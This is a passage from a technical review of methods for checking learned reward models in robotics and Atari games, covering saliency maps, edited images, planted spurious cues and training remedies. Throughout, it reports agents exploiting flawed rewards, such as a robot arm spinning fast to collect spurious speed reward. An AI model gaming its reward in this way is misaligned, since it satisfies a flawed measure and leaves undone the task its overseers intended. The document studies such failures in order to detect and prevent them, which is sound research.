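In Hero, the bright areas of the maps were things that matter in the game, yet the trained player never scored. In Q*bert, the researchers could not interpret the maps, yet the player scored 40 times as much as the best run it had learned from. It did so by making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the ranked runs, so the high score doesn't show that the learned reward was accurate either.

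The size of the patch matters more on camera images. A 3-by-3 patch covers less than 0.02% of a 224-by-224 image. Hiding that much of a robot arm leaves the rest in view, so a network that relies on the arm's position may give almost the same score. A patch large enough to hide the arm may also hide an object. Camera images also have no default background colour to fill the patch with, so a grey patch on a table looks like a new object.

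Covering part of a shared background may change the score even if the background has no effect on the ranking, so an occlusion test can mislead in the same way as a class activation map. An engineer can avoid this by covering the same patch in the preferred and rejected frames and recording how the difference between their scores changes.

### The gradient at each pixel

The gradient gives a value for every pixel without covering anything. For pixel $j$ it is

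$$g_j = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_j},$$

the rate at which the score changes as that pixel becomes slightly brighter. A saliency map of this kind plots the size of $g_j$ across the image. One backward pass through the network computes all the values, while an occlusion map needs a new score for every position of the patch.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. In the task with the off-limits zone, the true reward falls by 2 as soon as the object comes within the safe distance. A network that reproduced this step exactly would have no gradient from the penalty except at the boundary. If the object were well inside the zone, the penalty would lower the reward by 2 in every frame but would not appear on the map.

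Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used gradients for a small grid, where each pixel has its own meaning, and occlusion for Atari games, where the relevant features are blocks of pixels. Their occlusion maps blur each region instead of masking it, which removes information about exactly where something is. Several more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, performed poorly on their rewards. They knew of no earlier work that applied such methods to reward functions, although the T-REX maps had appeared the previous year. Tien and colleagues later used saliency maps in their study of misidentified rewards.

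### A wrong rule in a small grid

Michaud and colleagues used the maps to form guesses, then tested those guesses with images they made by hand. Their clearest case is the game CoinFlipGoal, played on an 11-by-11 greyscale image. A goal block appears at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the agent earns 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a network on the moves of an expert player. It learned to predict the true reward, without rankings, from the image before each move, $s$, and the image after it, $s'$. This should be easier than learning from preferences, since every training example comes with the correct reward.

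The game's code finds the goal in $s$ and checks whether the agent covers that position in $s'$. The learned reward had a much larger gradient for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$, so it was very unlikely to be following the same rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network returned 0 if a goal block was visible in $s'$ and 1 if none was. This rule fits the training data because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

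The gradient map could not confirm the guess because many rules use the same pixels, so the researchers created three moves that never occur in the game.

| Hand-made move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent covers one of two goal blocks | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent reaches a goal, with many more on the grid | 1 | Negative |

The first two results match the guess. The last score was negative, so their refined guess was that the network was subtracting reward for visible goal blocks.

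The researchers tested such a reward in a new setting, TwoGoals, where both corners always contain a goal. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. These values are wrong, but agents trained on them still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal earned more than not reaching one. To expose the fault, the researchers imagined a different change, in which touching a certain object removes every goal block. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object.

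Their Atari results support the same conclusion. The score display affected the learned reward most consistently in Seaquest, and the ball did in Breakout. Seaquest updates its score display in the same frame that the player earns a point, so a network can detect the point from the changed digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work. When the researchers removed the display, the Seaquest reward became much noisier, but the Breakout reward did not change.

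The agents' results did not follow this pattern. With the display, an agent trained on the learned Seaquest reward earned 41% as much as one trained on the true reward. Without the display, it earned 58% as much. For Breakout, the figures were 39% with the display and 35% without it. A large change in the reward's output was therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would learn from it. A robot reward that depends on the arm may be faulty, but an engineer still needs to check whether the robot can gain by exploiting that dependence.

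### Comparing two runs from the same starting point

Hand-made images take time to construct, and some show situations that could never occur. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, proposed generating comparisons automatically. Their method takes part of a run, returns to the state where that part began, and finds a different sequence of actions from there. The user sees both versions with the average reward of each and tries to work out which difference in behaviour explains the difference in reward. Every state in the alternative run is possible, because the agent reached it by acting.

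A search algorithm chooses which pairs to show. It favours pairs that differ greatly in reward but behave similarly, and it applies four other criteria, such as short length. The researchers tested the method on a reward for a grid game in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. In place of human users, they trained a small neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-chosen features, and had it predict the rewards of new runs. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at no more than 0.60, so the pairs conveyed some of what the reward depended on but left out a good deal.

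Wehner and colleagues found only one earlier attempt to interpret a deep learned reward, by Michaud and colleagues. Wehner's group tested a single reward in a single game, and they expect large environments to be harder to cover.

For the grouping task, an engineer could run a simulator twice from the same state, with the arm pushing the objects in one run and swinging past them in the other. If both runs earned similar rewards, the engineer would suspect that the reward model was responding to the arm rather than the objects. The method is less suited to the opposite test, in which the objects reach the goal while the arm stays behind, because the robot cannot move the objects without touching them.

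### Four edits that would test the arm hypothesis

A simulator can place things wherever the engineer likes, which makes a more direct test possible. Take the earlier scene, with the two objects 0.4 and 0.5 metres from the goal and 0.1 metres apart, for a true reward of −0.6. Let the gripper be 0.6 metres from the goal. The engineer renders this frame, then makes four edited versions of it:

1. Erase the arm and show the table behind it.
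2. Replace the table's texture and leave everything else alone.
3. Move the gripper 0.4 metres closer to the goal, passing beside the objects, which stay in place.
4. Move both objects 0.4 metres closer to the goal and leave the arm in place.

Suppose a good reward model outputs the true reward, and a bad one outputs minus the gripper's distance from the goal. Both give the original frame the same score, so only edited versions of the frame can distinguish them. A reward model can also fail by depending on the table's texture.

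| Frame | Good reward | Reward based on the gripper | Reward based on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Arm erased | −0.6 | Changes, by an unknown amount | −0.6 |
| New table texture | −0.6 | −0.6 | Changes, by an unknown amount |
| Only the arm moves | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Only the objects move | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Both move | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

A learned reward has an arbitrary zero point and scale, so a change of 0.4 means nothing by itself. The last row provides a unit of measurement. If $x$ is the original frame, $x_A$ the frame in which only the arm moves, and $x_{AO}$ the frame in which both move, the arm's share of the change is

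$$\frac{\hat r(x_A) - \hat r(x)}{\hat r(x_{AO}) - \hat r(x)}.$$

Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number does not change this ratio. The ratio is 0 for the good reward, 1 for the reward based on the gripper, and 0.9 for the mixture that gradient descent found in the two-feature example. It is meaningless if the denominator is close to zero, as it is for the reward based on the table, but in that case the network has failed to reward the correct behaviour at all.

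The engineer should repeat the edits over several hundred layouts and many textures, and with networks trained from several random seeds, because one scene is not enough. For RAPL, the engineer has to edit every frame of a run, recompute the matching with the expert videos, and compare the total rewards.

#### Images unlike the training data

The usual objection to testing a network on edited images is that it never trained on anything like them, so its score may change because the image is strange, whatever the network normally relies on. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) raises this objection to saliency maps made by covering or blurring parts of a game's screen. Editing only the pixels creates images that the game could not have produced, and the network's output for them may not be meaningful. The paper recommends changing the game's state and letting the game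 draw the image.

Rendering the edits in a simulator follows that advice, but the objection to erasing the arm still applies, because every training frame contained one. If the score changes when the arm is erased, the network might depend on where the arm is, or it might only be reacting to an empty table. Replacing the arm with one of another colour or make, in the same pose, is a milder change that helps to distinguish these explanations. If the score stays the same after the arm is erased, the result is easier to interpret, because a network that relied on the arm would be unlikely to give the same score by chance across hundreds of scenes.

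The objection is much weaker when the edit moves only the arm, because the robot can produce such a frame itself as soon as it starts to learn. If the frame gets a high score, the robot is rewarded for producing it, whether the score comes from a learned dependence on the arm or from an error on an unfamiliar picture. This edit is therefore the most useful of the four for predicting bad behaviour.

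An edit can also change more than the engineer intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving the arm may uncover an object it had partly hidden, or cast a shadow on the goal. The engineer can check for this by counting how many pixels of each object are visible before and after the edit.

Tian and colleagues support their explanation with heat maps and the behaviour of trained robots, but they do not report scores for these four edits. Their images of the Kuka arm are a related change, but they show only heat maps for those images. The colour-swap experiment by Hwang and colleagues comes closer, because they measured how a changed scene affected the rankings of an image-based robot reward. Their result shows that the approach works on such rewards, but the cue they tested was the colour of an object, so the question about the arm remains open.

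### Heat maps when the answer is known

The easiest way to find out whether a map can be trusted is to test the method on a network whose behaviour the researcher already knows. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, one layer at a time from last to first, and drew a new map after each step. A method that explains what the network has learned should give a different map once that learning is gone.

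The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced maps that barely changed even when every layer was random. For two other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A viewer could still make out the shape of the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost immediately. The maps looked right because they mostly reproduced the edges in the picture. An edge detector, which involves no network or training, produced images much like some of the saliency maps.

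In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Some of the network's maps still highlighted the digit in each picture, and an analyst could have accepted those maps as explanations.

For the robot reward models, shuffling the preference labels is a more useful test than randomising every layer, which would mostly destroy ImageNet weights that the labels never influenced. An engineer could shuffle the 150 rankings, retrain the last layer, and draw the maps again. If the arm is as bright as before, its brightness does not come from the person's preferences.

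Passing these tests is not enough. The channel-averaged map would pass the test with random weights because it depends directly on the weights of the last layer. But it also changes when a rotation alters those weights without changing the reward. The test can't detect this flaw because it only checks whether a map responds enough to the network.

Failing the check may not be decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the original check to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a lot when the weights are randomized, and concludes that they highlight what the model really uses. That conclusion goes further than the check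 allows, for the same reason as with the channel-averaged map.

#### Planted cues

A harder test is whether a map reveals a spurious feature in a network that has learned one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added three cues to the training images of classifiers for X-rays and dog breeds: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class, so a network could use it as a shortcut.

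The researchers edited images to find out which networks had taken the shortcut. They added the cue to pictures of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network spurious if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. They then judged the maps against these labels.

When the researchers knew the cue and tested images that contained it, the maps could reveal a tag or stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they used only images without the cue, as a user who didn't suspect the cue would, none of the methods could reliably distinguish a network that relied on it from a normal one. The maps also wrongly indicated that normal networks depended on cues they did not use.

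They then asked 200 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use, and warned only some of them that the network might rely on a spurious cue. No type of explanation helped the unwarned participants detect the fault. The only method that helped the warned participants measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, and it worked only for visible cues.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is often in the maps even when people can't see it. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained a separate classifier to identify the kind of network from a single heat map. On pictures of simple shapes, its accuracy was 80% when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lowest,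 at 59% to 69%, on images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. Training the classifier also requires examples of networks with and without the fault, so someone must already suspect a particular cue to build it.

The robot arm is visible and theory gave reason to suspect it, so it is the kind of cue for which maps work best. False alarms are the greater concern, because a map can be bright over the arm even when the reward model does not depend on the arm. The only way to know how often this happens is to draw maps for reward models that have passed the edited-image test.

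### Claims about game-playing agents

Atrey and colleagues looked at how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of them used the map to propose an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had seen a diver and "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

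The researchers tested three plausible claims of their own by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, players often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks, and a trained agent's map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness around the tunnel changed, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it.

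In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, the map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. The researchers altered the score display in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or changing it at random. The agent played worse, by amounts that varied with the change, but the score's brightness on the map stayed nearly the same. The map highlighted something the agent depended on, but it didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm.

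The last claim was that enemies become brighter as they approach the player. The researchers thought they saw this when watching the game, but the pattern came from their expectations. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

These agents are policies, but the Amidar result is still relevant to robot rewards because it shows that a region's brightness in the map may not match the effect of changing that region. The enemy result is another reason to be cautious about the twelve images from Tian and colleagues.

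### Attention that predicted robustness

There is also evidence for attention maps, though it comes from a different use of them. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 pretrained image networks as the frozen encoders of robot policies. The policies learned ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave, by copying an expert. The researchers then changed the lighting or textures, or added unrelated objects, and recorded how often the robot still succeeded.

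For the transformers among these networks, the researchers measured how well the last layer's attention weights outlined objects. They used the Jaccard index, which is the area the attention and the object share divided by the area that either covers. If the attention covers 40 squares of a grid, the object covers 30, and they share 20, the index is 20/50, or 0.4. A higher index correlated strongly with better performance after the visual changes. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted success poorly for the same networks. The networks with the highest index also kept the best performance as the researchers added more distracting objects.

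Burns and colleagues checked this on a physical robot that had to pick up a screwdriver under new lighting. The robot succeeded in four of ten attempts with an encoder that had a high index, and never succeeded with an encoder designed for robot control. Such a small test is only weak support, but its result agrees with the much larger set of simulated results.

This study avoids most of the weaknesses of the RAPL maps. It uses real attention weights, replaces visual judgment with a number, and compares that number with the robot's success across many networks. However, its result is about groups of networks. A high index makes a policy more likely to cope with a new background, but it doesn't show which parts of an image any one policy depends on. The experiments also did not include rewards.

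The same design would work for rewards. An engineer could train 50 direct models on different samples of rankings, measure how much of each map falls on the objects, and compare this with the arm's share of the score in the edited images. If the two were closely related, a map alone would be a quick warning sign for later models. The published RAPL maps can't establish such a relationship because they cover only three networks, one of which uses a different type of reward.

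## Controlled experiments: adding a misleading cue and removing it

Controlled experiments change how a reward model is trained, whereas probes and edited images are used to examine it after training. Researchers can add a misleading cue to the training data and see whether the reward model learns it. If it does, the experiment shows that a learner can be misled. They can also remove a suspected cue and see whether the robot behaves better. If it does, the cue, or something removed along with it, mattered in that data set.

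In many of these experiments, the reward model receives the scene as a list of numbers, so that researchers can add or remove one cue precisely. The results therefore apply to learning from preferences in general, and only indirectly to networks that use images as input.

### High accuracy and a spinning arm

Tien and colleagues studied three simulated tasks: the Reacher and Feeding tasks described earlier, and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The reward model's inputs were quantities such as joint angles, speeds and distances, not images.

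The researchers trained an expert robot on the true reward, then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, varying the share from none to all. They collected 324 runs and used the true reward to label every possible pair, which gave $324 \times 323 / 2 = 52{,}326$ labels. That is far more than anyone would collect from people, although the labels cover only 324 different runs.

The experiments tested for reward misidentification, in which a learned reward predicts held-out labels well but produces bad behaviour when a robot trains on it. Each robot trained for a million steps, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

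| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned reward's totals for the two robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that in all three tasks, the failing robot collected more of the learned reward than the robot that did the task properly. The robots therefore failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because they had not learned to collect it.

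In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The training runs included robots that folded their arms without spinning, and the reward model correctly ranked them below robots that reached the target. But in the training data, states with a high true reward also had slightly higher joint speeds, and the model had learned to add a little reward for speed. Suppose it added 0.1 per unit of speed and speeds in the training runs differed by at most 5 units. This would change a frame's score by at most 0.5, which would seldom alter a ranking. A robot spinning at 100 units would get 10 from speed alone in every frame.

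Tien and colleagues found this with gradient maps. Because each input was a named quantity, a map could show how the reward responded to each one at each moment of a run, without anyone having to interpret regions of an image. The gradient for joint speed was small, which on its own would have made speed look unimportant, so the researchers also plotted how much each quantity varied during the run. Joint speeds had a very large range. In Feeding, the gradient for the signed difference between spoon and mouth stayed nearly constant. With a correct reward, it would have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

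### Removing the irrelevant features

The researchers then retrained the Reacher reward without the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates, none of which play a part in the true reward. They kept the distance from tip to target. The robot did much better. When they removed only some of the extra features, performance fell almost linearly with the number that remained. These results give better evidence than the gradient maps do that the extra features caused the failure.

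Accuracy on held-out pairs also rose slightly, so the labels had contained some evidence against relying on the irrelevant features. But accuracy was a poor guide overall to how well the robot would perform, since in several of the experiments the robot did worse with a more accurate reward model.

In Feeding, removing irrelevant features did not help because the true reward uses the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The same could happen with camera images, where hiding the arm would not fix a reward that tracks the objects but incorrectly measures their distance from the goal.

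Itch Scratching failed for another reason. To scratch, the robot had to touch the target, move the point of contact by a minimum distance and keep the force below a limit. Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all the necessary quantities, removed the irrelevant ones, used error-free labels, and tried larger networks and more data, but the robot still did not learn to scratch. When they added a feature that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply. They suspect that the network had learned simple correlations because the real rule combines many quantities. If that is right, removing one cue may just make the network rely on another.

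Hiding a necessary feature from the reward model also lowered the success rate. When the Feeding reward model had no information about the food, the robot succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the model had all the relevant features (these runs had higher success rates than those in the table). The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that also couldn't observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded in 99.0% of attempts. A camera with a poor view of the objects might cause a similar failure even if the arm were invisible.

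#### Errors in the labels, and attempted repairs

Tien and colleagues also simulated people who sometimes choose the worse run, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Only about 3% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high, but the robots did far worse.

The researchers compared the learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. On states from the Feeding training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 compared with 0.165). On the states that robots visited while learning, it was farther away (0.164 compared with 0.130), so an engineer who compared the two only on the training data would have picked the worse one.

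Adding labels helped much more in some tasks than in others. Increasing the number of labeled pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher. The researchers also tried a penalty for leaving the region the training data covered, but the robot exploited the penalty too and did even worse.

In their last attempt, Tien and colleagues kept collecting labels while the robot learned. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new runs from the latest robot, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and updated the reward. The robot's behaviour stayed poor. Christiano and colleagues had found that fresh comparisons prevented this kind of exploitation. New labels may be a less reliable fix than that earlier result suggested, though Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary.

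### Planted cues in a grid world

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, so that they would know the misleading cue in advance. Its six tasks take place on a small grid, and the reward model receives a list of numbers. There are three kinds of cue:

- **An extra observation.** The agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops. On runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, but the agent can make the water still anywhere.
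- **Position.** The goal is nearly always in the same place during training and can be elsewhere in the test.
- **Colour.** The agent has to fetch a key. Most keys in training are yellow and most other objects are not, while in the test any object can have any colour.

For position and colour, the misleading arrangement appears in training with 90% probability. The water is the closest parallel to the robot arm because the agent's own movements change it and the agent can reproduce the rewarded appearance without doing the task.

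The researchers compared standard training with their own method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), which chooses some of the comparisons. IMPEC keeps a list of runs sorted from best to worst. It picks the run whose place in the list would give the most information about the network's weights, and the simulated person compares that run with others until its place is found. If the new run beats one in the middle of the list, it must also beat all those below, so a few answers produce many labels. A full list of 30 runs can supply up to 435 labels.

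This could help with spurious cues because a model that is uncertain whether the water or the goal matters will be most uncertain about runs in which the two conflict, and labels for those runs can show which one matters. Both methods used the same number of answers, 300 for the easier tasks and 600 for Lava-Position and Go to Door.

| Task | Planted cue | Standard training | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
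| Empty | Still water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Still water | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Goal's usual place | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Go to Door | Door's usual wall | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| Fetch | Yellow keys | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |

The scores are average true returns over five seeds. IMPEC had higher average returns in most tasks, but only one of the six differences would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as not particularly strong. In a larger set of 25 seeds, they counted a run as failed if its average return was 10 or less. Standard training failed six times and IMPEC twice. They report a p-value of 0.082 for this difference, while a one-sided exact test on the same counts gives about 0.12.

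Choosing comparisons actively was not enough by itself. Two existing methods that pick individual pairs did about as well as standard training, and one of them scored only 7.3 in the Empty task. When the researchers removed the sorted list from IMPEC but still chose comparisons actively, it failed in six of 25 runs, the same as standard training.

Standard training improved with more data. Some runs still failed with 900 labelled pairs, but with 1,500 its results were about as consistent as IMPEC's, although this took five times as many answers from the person. Extra pairs can help here because still water does not always mean success. In one task, for example, obstacles sometimes stop the agent far from the goal.

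### Giving a reason with each preference

In Hwang and colleagues' cube experiment, the standard reward model followed colour instead of size. Their proposed remedy, ReCouPLe, requires a short reason with each label, such as "the cube is larger".

A frozen language network turns the task description into a list of numbers $\theta$ and the reason into another list $\psi$. A trainable encoder turns the video into a list $\phi$ of the same length, and the score is the dot product $\phi\cdot\theta$. ReCouPLe splits the video's list into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

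$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

The score splits in the same way into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to $r_{\parallel}$ alone. The stricter of two versions also adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two videos' values of $r_{\perp}$. A further term limits $r_{\parallel}$'s share of the score, so that the encoder does not put the whole score into it.

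For example, let $\theta = (1, 1)$ and $\psi = (1, 0)$, and suppose the preferred video has the embedding $(0.9, 0.8)$ and the other has $(0.4, 0.1)$. The parts along the reason score 0.9 and 0.4, and the remaining parts score 0.8 and 0.1. The penalty is $(0.8 - 0.1)^2 = 0.49$. Training reduces the penalty by bringing the remaining parts' scores closer together, so the predicted preference depends more on the parts along the reason.

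The projection alone cannot make the first number track size. The encoder is trainable, so if every large cube were red, it could encode colour in that number and satisfy every term. Using the same reason in several tasks with different colours makes this less likely. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up or pull it, and blue when the robot has to push or place it. A standard model can favour red in one task and blue in another because each task has its own $\theta$. But the direction for "the cube is larger" is the same in all four tasks, so size is simpler to encode in the first number.

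The results with camera images show how much each factor contributed. Each figure is the share of pairs the reward model ranked correctly after the researchers swapped the colours.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Standard, four tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Four tasks, reason as an extra training signal | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
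| Four tasks, reason with projection | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Adding tasks in which the cue pointed the other way produced almost half of the total gain for picking, before anyone gave a reason. With only picking and pushing, the projection reached 71%.

Another of their experiments tested the effect of background colour. In a pushing task, the preferred videos had a blue background and the rejected ones a grey background. In a second task with a wall, the preferred videos had the grey background and the rejected ones the blue. The rejected robots also moved far more erratically, but the standard model still relied mostly on the background. When the colours were swapped, it ranked only 23% of pairs correctly in the pushing task and 11% in the task with the wall. A looser version of ReCouPLe, which lets $r_{\perp}$ differ as long as $r_{\parallel}$ differs more, reached 79% and 90%.

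ReCouPLe also transferred to a new task, though the results were weaker. After training on three tasks with lists of numbers as input, the standard model correctly ranked 55% of pairs from a fourth task, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe correctly ranked 66%. Guessing would score 50%.

People would not have to explain every choice. In the two-task version that used lists of numbers, accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 78% when a quarter of the pairs had reasons and 82% when all of them did. But a program wrote all the labels and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct. Hwang and colleagues note that real reasons may be noisy or costly, and that they tested only in simulation. To use this method on the grouping task, an engineer would also need videos in which the same reason, perhaps "the objects stay together", goes with different arm movements.

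### Imitation rewards that identify the demonstrator

Some of the clearest image-based evidence comes from adversarial imitation, a different way of learning a reward. A network called a discriminator learns to distinguish frames of an expert's demonstrations from frames of the robot's attempts. The robot's reward for a frame is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the frame comes from the expert. The reward is 0.69 when $D$ is 50% and 0.01 when $D$ is 1%.

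A reward model can use any difference between the two sets of frames to tell them apart. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* with simulated arms, 100 human demonstrations per task and 64-by-64-pixel camera images. When they changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, the standard method did worse at lifting a block.

The researchers then left the gripper unchanged and put two irrelevant blocks on the table. The standard method's reward fell from about 165 to about 30, out of a possible 200. This version already cut off successful attempts so that success would remain a sign of the expert. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. When the researchers showed it 25 new demonstrations by people, it classified them as the robot's.

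To check this explanation, Żołna and colleagues kept the extra blocks but started the robot's attempts from the layouts in the demonstrations. The blocks' positions then no longer showed who was acting, and the standard method did much better. This test isolates the effect of the correlation better than removing the blocks does, because the images still contain the same objects.

TRAIL uses the first ten frames of each expert demonstration and each robot attempt. Neither the expert nor the robot has done much by then, so a discriminator that can tell the two sets of frames apart must be using something irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them. With the extra blocks on the table, TRAIL earned a reward of about 180.

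A similar method could work for rankings. An engineer could add pairs of opening frames labelled as equally good, which would discourage a score based on the table or the lighting. These pairs would do less to discourage a score based on the arm, because the arm has hardly moved in those frames. Żołna and colleagues also tried frames of a robot acting at random, with similar results. Those frames would help more with the arm, since an arm moving at random often leaves the objects where they are.

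Backgrounds can have the same effect as the extra blocks. *SeMAIL* (2023) describes an experiment with a simulated running cheetah in which different videos played behind the expert and the learner. The discriminator gave the learner a near-zero probability of being the expert, so the learner received almost no reward whatever it did. After the method separated the cheetah from its background, the probability was close to 0.5.

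These results probably overstate the danger for preference learning. As the imitating robot improves, it behaves more like the expert, until the network can tell them apart only by irrelevant differences. A preference label records which behaviour was better, so it doesn't push the network towards irrelevant features in this way.

### Hiding the arm

If the reward model should ignore the robot's arm, an engineer could remove the arm from the images before training. Researchers have tried this mostly on policies, to help them transfer between robots. *Shadow* (2025) tested replacing the robot's pixels with a plain mask during both training and evaluation. On a physical robot, the success rate for stacking was 70% with the robot visible and 76% with the mask. Results for other tasks were similarly close, so the policies evidently did not need the arm's colour and texture.

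A mask still shows the arm's outline, however, so a network can locate the gripper about as easily as from the original picture. Masking therefore removes the arm's appearance but keeps its position, which is the suspected cue in the grouping task. *Cloak* (2026) varies the mask during training so that the policy also works with robots absent from the training data, which might make the outline less informative. It computes the mask from the robot's known geometry because learned segmentation sometimes leaves part of the robot visible or covers an object by mistake.

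Inpainting goes further than masking by filling the hole with a plausible background. *Phantom* (2025), which trains policies on videos of people, compares three ways of removing the human arm in a sweeping task. The success rate was 84% with a high-quality inpainting method, 76% with a crude one and 60% with a mask alone. These results are for policies, which need information about the arm's position. *Phantom* draws a robot into the training images after removing the human, and *Masquerade* (2025) also found such an overlay essential.

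One of the few direct tests of removing a misleading cue from a reward model's input had poor results. *VIEW* (2024) examines WHIRL, an earlier method for learning from human videos, which computes its reward from videos with both the person and the robot inpainted out. The inpainting varied from frame to frame and the reward varied with it, so the robot sometimes received a high reward without moving the object. Removing the arm had introduced a new irrelevant feature, the inpainting errors, which may even reveal the arm's position because they occur where it was.

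Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, avoid repainting by computing the reward only from the objects. They track points on the objects that matter to the task and train a network on human videos to predict how each point should move next. If $\Delta p$ is the predicted movement of a point and $\Delta q$ the movement observed in the robot's video, the reward for a step is

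$$r_t = \sum_{\text{points}} \max\left(\frac{\Delta p \cdot \Delta q}{\lVert \Delta p\rVert\,\lVert \Delta q\rVert},\, 0\right).$$

A point that moves in the predicted direction scores 1, one that moves at 60 degrees to it scores 0.5, and one that moves backwards scores 0. The arm has no points, so its position cannot earn reward directly. The score does not depend on how far a point moves, so small tracking errors in random directions on a motionless object would earn about 0.32 per point on average unless the software filters them out. Verghese and Atkeson report that robots improved their success rate by over 30% in an hour of practice, but that result is for the whole system and does not show how much leaving out the arm contributed.

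### Guiding what the model uses

Instead of changing the image, an engineer can penalise the network for using the wrong part of it. Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, did this for image classifiers. A second network, which links images with text, produces a map of where the named object is. Training then compares this target map with the classifier's class activation map, after scaling each to add up to 1. If the target has shares $T_i$ and the classifier's map has shares $C_i$, the penalty is

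$$\sum_i T_i \log\frac{T_i}{C_i}.$$

For example, if the target puts 0.9 on the objects and 0.1 on the arm, and the classifier's map puts 0.2 on the objects and 0.8 on the arm, the penalty is about 1.15. It is zero when the maps agree. Yang first trained the classifier normally, then added the penalty, and reports better results than standard training on three benchmarks, including one where the type of bird in a photograph correlated with the background.

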